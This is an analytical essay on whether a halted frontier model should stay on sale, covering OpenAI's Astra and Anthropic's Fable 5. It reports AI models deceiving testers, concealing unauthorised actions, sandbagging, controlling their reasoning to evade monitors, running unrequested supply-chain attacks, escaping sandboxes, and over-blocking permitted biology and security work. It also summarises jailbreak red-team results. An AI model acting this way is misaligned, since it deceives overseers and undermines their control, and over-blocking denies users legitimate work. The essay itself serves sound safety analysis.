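The best-known harm from withdrawing a model is to computer security. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers discover them. The benefit depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If attackers will have a comparable model within that time, withholding Osprey deprives defenders of months in which they could have been repairing software.

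Defenders can have a head start only if attackers don't get the same help at the same time, so the argument favours serving trusted defenders over the general public. That is a narrower service than developers may want to sell. A developer could also provide some of the benefit without customers, by scanning important programs itself and sending out the results. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the people who maintain the software.

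That approach has limits, because Larkfield's staff can't inspect a hospital's private network from outside and know less about it than the people who run it. Trusted defenders therefore have a good claim to use Osprey directly. OpenAI has commercial reasons for making the same case. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical revenue stream. That revenue can also pay for the next model.

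Developers can also argue that if they withdraw a model, its users will move to models with weaker safeguards. This increases the danger only if those models also have the dangerous ability. Someone who used Osprey to write letters can switch to a less guarded model without putting anyone at greater risk. No other model currently matches Osprey's skill at finding software flaws, so a criminal who wanted that skill would have no equivalent model to switch to.

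The claim that users would move to rivals is therefore weakest when the halted model is far ahead of the others. It becomes stronger as rivals catch up, but by then the halted model is less exceptional. Larkfield can reduce the loss by offering its older model, Heron, to customers who lose access to Osprey. Even so, a long withdrawal could shift customers and influence to a less careful company. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is an executive's estimate of a lost lead, and it doesn't show how many users would choose a more dangerous product.

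A training halt may also be easier to start if the developer can keep selling the current model. If every halt meant withdrawing that model, executives would have a reason to interpret test results generously or postpone a test. This is perhaps the best argument for deciding separately whether to halt training and whether to halt sales, although it concerns developers' behaviour more than users' needs.

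Restrictions also reduce the benefits counted in premise 4. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A fair comparison with withdrawal would use both the harms and the benefits of the restricted service, rather than combining its safety with the usefulness of the unrestricted model.

### Three triggers for the same model

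How well the argument works depends on what triggered the halt. Suppose Larkfield halts Osprey's training in March in three scenarios that have the same weights, customers and commercial pressures and differ only in the test result.

**Skill at cyberattack.** In this scenario Osprey can break into well-defended systems, but it follows instructions and stays within the limits its users set. The main danger is a malicious user, which refusals, monitoring and checks on users address. Trusted defenders also benefit from this ability. Larkfield has a reasonable case for giving them the full model and everyone else a guarded version.

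Premise 2 still needs monitoring. OpenAI defines one form of Critical cyber capability in terms of a "tool-augmented model", so better tools could change what Osprey can do after the halt begins. Larkfield would need to repeat its tests when a major new harness appeared, and restrict service further if the safeguards no longer held.

**Ability to automate AI research.** Suppose instead that Osprey is unremarkable at cyberattack but can do the work of an AI research team. One of OpenAI's measures for the Critical level in this field is whether a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. At that rate, three months of work would yield fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. A training halt would reduce this gain, because researchers could not test their ideas in large runs, but would not eliminate it.

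Since much of the danger comes from internal use, Larkfield could keep selling Osprey for accounting or translation while barring its own staff from using it to develop more capable models. It would also need to stop rival AI laboratories from buying Osprey to do the same. Checks on customers' identity and purpose would help, but they would not restrict Larkfield's internal use, since its researchers are who they claim to be.

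Someone can worry about automated research and still support selling a model widely for ordinary uses. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, suggest that with the right preparation, society might manage the risks of automated research while AI's capabilities spread more broadly than they do today. They want governments to prepare ways to slow such research in case slowing it becomes necessary. A halt on Osprey that followed this approach would restrict research use more tightly than everyday use.

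**Deception found in testing.** In the last scenario, Osprey falsely tells testers that it has completed a task and conceals actions it took without permission. Similarly, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

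Safeguards against malicious users don't solve this problem because the user may be innocent. A hospital might ask Osprey to tidy up its appointment records. Even if Larkfield has verified the hospital's identity and a classifier has correctly found the request harmless, Osprey could delete records it was told to keep and report that everything is in order. Admitting only trustworthy customers doesn't prevent this, and may increase the damage if those customers give the model access to important systems.

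OpenAI's framework treats a misaligned model as a separate route to harm, with its own safeguards. A developer could argue that the model can't act alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions are reliable, that people and monitors will catch harmful actions, or that the system gives it no way to carry them out. A test result showing deception directly undermines the arguments from values and obedience. It also weakens the evidence of the model's limits, because a model that deceives testers about its actions might also deceive them about its abilities. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for deliberately performing differently in a test than in real use.

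The remaining arguments are strongest when they don't depend on the model's honesty. Larkfield could serve Osprey without tools, or have a person approve every action before it takes effect. It could also log the model's actions and compare them with what the model reports. Monitoring the model's written reasoning is less reliable, because a model may leave out its intention to cheat. Severe restrictions might make some uses acceptable, but they would remove much of the reason for using an AI agent.

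Selling a model that misbehaves in tests has a precedent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so external controls can apparently contain some misbehaviour. Larkfield would find it harder to contain a model that also concealed what it had done. A later test with no violations would also be less reassuring, because Osprey might have learned to recognise tests.

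The deception case also reverses the usual relation between training and service, because the model may need more training before it is safe to serve. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for future versions and planned to use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Larkfield might likewise need to train Osprey further to correct it, at the risk of teaching it to hide its deception better. A halt that prohibited every change to the weights would preserve the fault, so anyone who argued for serving the frozen model would be arguing for serving one that its developer was forbidden to repair.

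## The sale of GPT-6 Astra after it crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is the closest real case to the sale of a halted model. Within four weeks in the summer of 2026, the company announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, paused part of its development, restarted its largest training run, confirmed the rating and began selling the model. But a break-in that did not involve Astra had already interrupted OpenAI's training, so the threshold explains only some of the delay.

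### From the July break-in to the September release

OpenAI learned a week after the fact that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, which also interrupted some of Astra's training. OpenAI said it needed to harden its training systems after the break-in, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gave the same reason. OpenAI did not publish the pause's start or end date, so it is unclear whether the pause overlapped with what the company discovered next about Astra.

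On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this on 7 August and paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Until then, OpenAI had required its new automated monitoring for training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in ordinary work by staff. If monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it covers.

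On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra jobs were also waiting to move to machines that met the new standard, and safety and alignment research had priority in the queue. The company continued smaller training runs, partly to collect evidence about how its models behaved before it started the large one.

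The large run resumed on 28 August to train future versions of Astra, not the version OpenAI was about to sell. The company formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September, limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

The break-in therefore caused the two-week pause, and crossing the threshold led to the extra controls on Astra and the limits on its cybersecurity functions. Both caused the hold on the largest run. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. Without the break-in, the test results would presumably still have interrupted some Astra work, but perhaps for less time.

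Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model yet. Both statements can be true, because a model can behave better than its predecessors and still misbehave.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

The strongest evidence for the rating comes from two long tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised the work but could not contribute ideas.

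Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra took at most 12 hours to find a previously unknown flaw and use it to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

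Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence. This public test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Astra's training data may have included information about some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unreported flaws during this test.

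Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold refers to hardened targets, so these results seem to conflict with OpenAI's own tests. Irregular gave Astra no access to the public internet, which may explain some of the difference.

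OpenAI's published evidence of attacks on hardened systems mainly covers one browser and one kernel, while one form of the threshold requires success against "many" systems. The company appears to have settled this uncertainty by choosing the higher rating, which brought stricter obligations.

### How Astra behaved in safety tests

OpenAI ran most of the safety tests itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception in AI models, also tested Astra before its release. OpenAI summarised their findings in its system card. The institute's figures for completed supply-chain attacks come from a later report, which The Next Web covered in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

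| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber jailbreak requests | 59% | 91.5% | OpenAI | Model alone, without classifiers |
| Attacked a decoy target | 56% | 0% | OpenAI | Very hard tasks, without production safeguards |
| Tried to get around a warning | 64% | 19% | OpenAI | Mostly low-stakes office tasks, without outside controls |
| Seriously misbehaved in coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI | Simulation of 54,218 internal tasks |
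| Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research | Simulated research task; far fewer runs for Sol |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | UK AI Security Institute | Full simulation, with cyber classifiers off |

To test Astra against jailbreaks, OpenAI used other AI models to write requests that might trick it into helping with a cyberattack. Half the requests came from a model that had not supplied any of Astra's training examples, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that model's style. However, the attacking models had designed their requests to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them, and the gap between its results and Astra's probably overstates the improvement.

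Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. In normal service, classifiers could then block the answer. Four private companies tested the model with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search, which had access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks. OpenAI then added protections against them.

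The decoy test imitates the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation its models were working on during the break-in and planted a second copy of each answer in the surrounding test system. A model could get this copy only by attacking something outside its assignment. Astra never tried to, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 55.4% to 59.6% across different versions of the test.

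OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of this test, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. On 9 September it revised the system card to emphasise that finding no failures in such a test does not establish that Astra will respect limits elsewhere. The test used only two decoy services, in one unusual kind of exercise.

OpenAI also gave Astra past coding requests from its own employees and simulated what would happen next. It found about half as many serious problems as with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a rule that prevented unreviewed code from going live. Nobody had tried to misuse the model in either case.

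**Supply-chain attacks.** In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and Astra appeared to have been given internet access by accident. Astra sometimes invented identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project to win its developers' trust, then submitted malicious code. Other AI models simulated the internet and everyone on it, so no real software was at risk.

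In OpenAI's launch results, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more clearly. The institute's later figure of 29.2% also describes a pre-release version, so it does not show that Astra became worse after OpenAI began selling it. The figure is presumably higher because the institute ran or counted the tests differently.

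The institute's comparison between models is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's decoy test and much worse in the institute's test. One possible reason is that completing a supply-chain attack takes skill, so a less capable model may try and fail. Astra may also have held back less because it suspected it was in a simulation. It often considered this in its reasoning and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulated environment. If it attacked only when it knew the target was fake, the result would be less worrying. But the institute noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits.

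Customers should see fewer such attacks with the classifiers on. The 29.2% measures what those safeguards have to contain, not how often Astra attacks software in normal use.

### A model that is harder to monitor

Astra's safeguards depend partly on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Automated monitors check this text for signs that the model intends to do something it shouldn't. OpenAI found that the monitors get less information from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra writes less of it.

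Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to think about anything except the question, its chain of thought described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, and it still gave the right answer. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens (pieces of words) long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol can do this only for problems that take a person under 4 minutes.

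Monitors can partly make up for missing reasoning by watching what the model does. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it only that something was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions still caught every attack.

A model's actions are less informative when it deliberately underperforms, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading their reasoning detected nearly all of Sol's sabotaged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform covertly.

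OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that most of this evasion happened when testers asked for it and that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. But some of the evidence for better behaviour depends on the model's chain of thought, which has become less informative. In the simulation of coding work, for example, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so some of the fall in serious problems could reflect Astra revealing less. The decoy test avoids this weakness because an attack on a decoy is visible whatever the model writes.

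OpenAI also found references to a possible test in Astra's output in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a possible test. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model's output contained such a reference, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious problems than Sol. That result is reassuring only if Astra's output reveals when it has recognised a possible test. Apollo Research found such references in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. Given this and its short time for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

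The monitor that can stop a customer's task reads the model's reasoning and actions. It runs alongside the model instead of approving each step first, so some harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause certain requests sent through OpenAI's API, because they carry no record linking them to earlier requests. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not published the limit.

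### Whether OpenAI applied its own halt

OpenAI says the framework worked as intended. The company found signs of a Critical capability, slowed Astra's development as the framework required, strengthened its safeguards, and released the model once the safeguards were sufficient. Axios also described the August slowdown as required by the framework.

One could argue that the halt rule never formally took effect. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ending the most important part of the pause, and confirmed the Critical rating four days later. In OpenAI's defence, it had acted since 7 August as though the rule might apply. If it had waited for certainty, it would have stopped work later or not at all.

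OpenAI also never stopped all work on Astra, since jobs that met the new security controls continued throughout August. If the framework allows a halt to apply job by job, OpenAI halted the jobs that fell short and met the halt's condition as it upgraded each one. If a halt must stop all further development, OpenAI did not carry one out.

OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the condition for release. Outside testers could not veto the release, and some had little time. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days, and the UK AI Security Institute did not complete its tests of whether monitors could follow Astra through long tasks.

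Based on the public evidence, OpenAI probably did not break its own rules. It applied a loosely worded halt to part of its work and decided for itself when the halt could end.

Outside reactions in August were divided. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing AI development means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and does not require a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. But he expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

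Others were more doubtful. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks, and warned that commercial pressure might cut the pause short. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers in the industry had found that the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asked whether the emergency measures would become permanent rules.

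All these comments came before the release, so they do not cover OpenAI's final decision or the test results behind it. The large run restarted within three weeks of the first warning about Astra, which is consistent with The Next Web's prediction, but it could also have restarted because the engineers had finished their work.

### The deactivated Hugging Face model

Two models played important parts in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Forlini, OpenAI deactivated one of them, an unreleased model that it has not publicly named. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was still OpenAI's leading product on 1 September.

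One reason for the distinction is safety, since customers used GPT-5.6 Sol with the production safeguards that were off during the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* explained. Another is commercial, since withdrawing an unreleased model affects no customers. The case shows that OpenAI will give up a model after a serious incident, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would give up one that earns money.

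### Astra during the September pause

The 11-day pause that began on 20 September is a clearer test because Astra was on sale at the time. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quoted the company as saying it was pausing both training and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Taken literally, this could have included customers' use of Astra.

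Astra almost certainly stayed on sale during the pause. According to The Tribune, OpenAI wrote that it had resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, which suggests that the pause covered only OpenAI's own use. The company also added products while training was paused. On 22 September it expanded the GPT-6 family with two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September it added safety information to Astra's system card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

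OpenAI had some reason to treat research and customer service separately, since the configuration error was in its research network. But the AI agents that tested its defences found ways to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to do this while also hiding from its monitors. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research had discovered a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, which implies that some of the weaknesses affected the protections around customers' models.

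### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's deceptive and unauthorised behaviour in tests, but kept the base model, the version from before the later stages of training, for further work. This is the opposite of a training halt, which stops further training but not necessarily release. OpenAI had planned the release for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

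The original Astra also exceeded its limits in some tests, yet OpenAI sold it. One difference is that OpenAI found Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the Astra already on sale. OpenAI seems to have given considerable weight to whether a new model behaves better than the one it would replace. Worse behavior is a sensible reason to reject an upgrade, but comparing two models cannot establish that the current one is safe enough to keep selling.

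Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI less than withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would have, because customers missed an upgrade but could keep using the older model. OpenAI has not yet had to choose between a halt and keeping the product that most of its customers depend on.

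## Classifiers that block dangerous requests from the general public

OpenAI sold Astra to the public behind several layers of safeguards. Anthropic has described a similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5 in more detail. Fable 5 did not trigger a training halt, but Anthropic faced the same problem as the developer of a halted model, because it wanted to sell the public a model that it considered too dangerous to release without restrictions. In June 2026 it released the model as Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to everyone. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Only the safeguards therefore prevent the public from using the model's ability to write working attacks on software.

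### What happens to a request

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, so the model may decline if a user asks it to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. It can take the whole conversation into account when it refuses. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, and Mythos 5 refused the later parts because of what the earlier ones added up to. A jailbreak can sometimes get past trained refusal, so Fable 5 has further protection that runs alongside the model.

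While the model processes a request, a small program called a probe reads its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which is a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. This takes little compute because the slower check runs on only a small share of requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's paper on the design, describes a trial on a month of real traffic to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system's refusal rate was 0.05%. The checks increased compute use by about 3.5%.

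*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described an earlier design with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checks an answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway, while the input classifier catches attempts to trick the output classifier. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic added attacks written by other AI systems to the training data and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

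The system usually sends a blocked request to a weaker model. Offensive cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block.

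Because blocked requests are rerouted to Opus 4.8, a malicious user gets no more help after the block than that model would give. In a long task, however, the block may come late. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws that OpenAI also used for Astra, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took an average of 27 turns to do so, and by then Fable 5 had already done some of the work.

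OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a system that can also pause an answer. Classifiers check the output as the model writes it, and in higher-risk cases a larger model reviews the conversation before the user sees any more. If the review finds the output unacceptable, the system withholds it.

Developers also consider who is asking. After a classifier flags a request, OpenAI may review the account's other conversations, which helps it distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher who uses the same technical terms. With Astra, OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" in its safeguards for Opus 5. Both companies search past traffic for patterns of misuse. A later review comes too late to block an answer, but it can give the company grounds to close an account or retrain a classifier.

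Fable 5 also has classifiers for requests that could help someone build a competing model. These cover some specialised work on training systems and chips, as well as attempts to copy Fable 5 by distillation. They would matter most if a model's skill at AI research had triggered the halt. Anthropic at first applied the restriction on AI development without telling users, but reversed this within days. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, but it concluded that hiding the safeguard had been a mistake.

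### The safety margin and its cost to users

A classifier will sometimes mistake a dangerous request for a harmless one. Anthropic reduces this risk by deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also offers some protection against weak jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly more past the classifier will probably unblock only requests in the margin, which were unlikely to do much harm.

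Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | How Fable 5's classifiers should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing attack code, testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
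| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying past flaws | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company blocked nearly all biology queries at launch, so someone who wanted help understanding a laboratory result would usually get a weaker model. Anthropic preferred this to delaying Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August it introduced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests, but Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

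*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also reduced Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though those tasks may have been harder.

The margin also weakens the argument that selling a halted model helps defenders, because Fable 5's classifiers blocked much of the everyday work of security professionals. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so at launch it offered defenders little that the weaker model didn't. The case for selling Fable 5 to the public therefore had to depend on its usefulness in other fields. Fable 5.1, released in September, is more useful to defenders because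 it is allowed to look for flaws in source code. Its classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which are more common among attackers because they often lack the source code.

### What a block rate of 99% means

In June, Amazon researchers reported a way of getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier against this technique and announced that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the technique the classifier was trained to recognise, and the block rate could be much lower if an attacker tried another. The figure also doesn't measure how often harmless users are interrupted, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would interrupt routine coding more often.

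Even a classifier that caught 99% of all malicious requests would be wrong most of the times it blocked something. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and mistakenly blocks 1% of the harmless ones:

- It catches 990 malicious requests and misses 10.
- It blocks 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless requests.
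- Of its 100,980 blocks, 990 are correct, or about 0.98%.

Fewer than one block in a hundred is correct because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by almost ten thousand to one. Changing the classifier's settings, or improving the classifier, gives different results. These figures are also invented:

| Classifier | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
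|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, blocks 1% of harmless requests | 10 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| Wider margin: catches 99.9%, blocks 5% | 1 | 499,950 | 0.2% |
| More precise: catches 99%, blocks 0.05% | 10 | about 5,000 | 17% |

The wider margin catches nine more dangerous requests but also blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones. Those extra blocks are easier to justify in biology, where a single answer may be enough to cause harm, than for cyberattacks that take many steps.

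With so many false alarms, a developer cannot treat one block as proof of bad intent. If it closed an account after every block in the first row, about 99 of every 100 closures would be mistakes. The developer can instead send the user to a weaker model, which is a much milder response, and close only accounts with repeated suspicious requests.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

The most worrying kind of jailbreak is a universal one, a single method that unblocks many kinds of dangerous request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested. For some models, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were not much harder to break, which suggests that the improvement came from work on safeguards. The institute later needed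 six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had identified, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

Fable 5 seems to have been harder to break. The table shows the main outside tests that Anthropic reported in its June system card and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. Some testers attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

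| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public contest with Gray Swan, a security company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private contest with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
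| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No complete attack using Fable 5.1 alone |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two of the dual-use questions |

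The contests probably made Fable 5 look somewhat safer than it was. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API, the interface that lets customers' own software send requests. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back in this way, completed 57% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks with Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. The UK institute warned against comparing its testing times across models, because it had to develop new methods for Fable 5 and was still working when Anthropic released the model.

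Better classifiers may still miss a dangerous task that an attacker splits into harmless-looking requests. In 10 sessions with Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs' testers divided a prohibited task into requests that looked educational or defensive, and never showed the model the overall aim. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve similar results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but a halted model far ahead of its competitors might help an attacker more by answering the same kinds of requests. Reviewing an account's activity across conversations could reveal the pattern if the attacker used the same account throughout.

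In the June system card, Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". A training halt could last months, so the safety of a public service would depend less on the classifiers' initial strength than on how quickly the developer found and fixed new jailbreaks.

### How severe a jailbreak should end public service

Developers find minor jailbreaks so often that withdrawing a model after each one would make public service impossible. To decide which ones matter, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

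- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different attack tasks the same method works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the method into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find or obtain the method.

Assessors score each criterion and add up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). They may raise the level if the total understates the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

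A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is at level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw then would have been severe, but today it would be at level 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

Under this measure, a jailbreak of a halted model is more serious when the model is far ahead of its rivals. It becomes less serious as other developers release comparable models, even if the halted model's safeguards never improve. The measure fairly reflects how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but if every developer used it, each could cite the others' releases to justify weaker protection.

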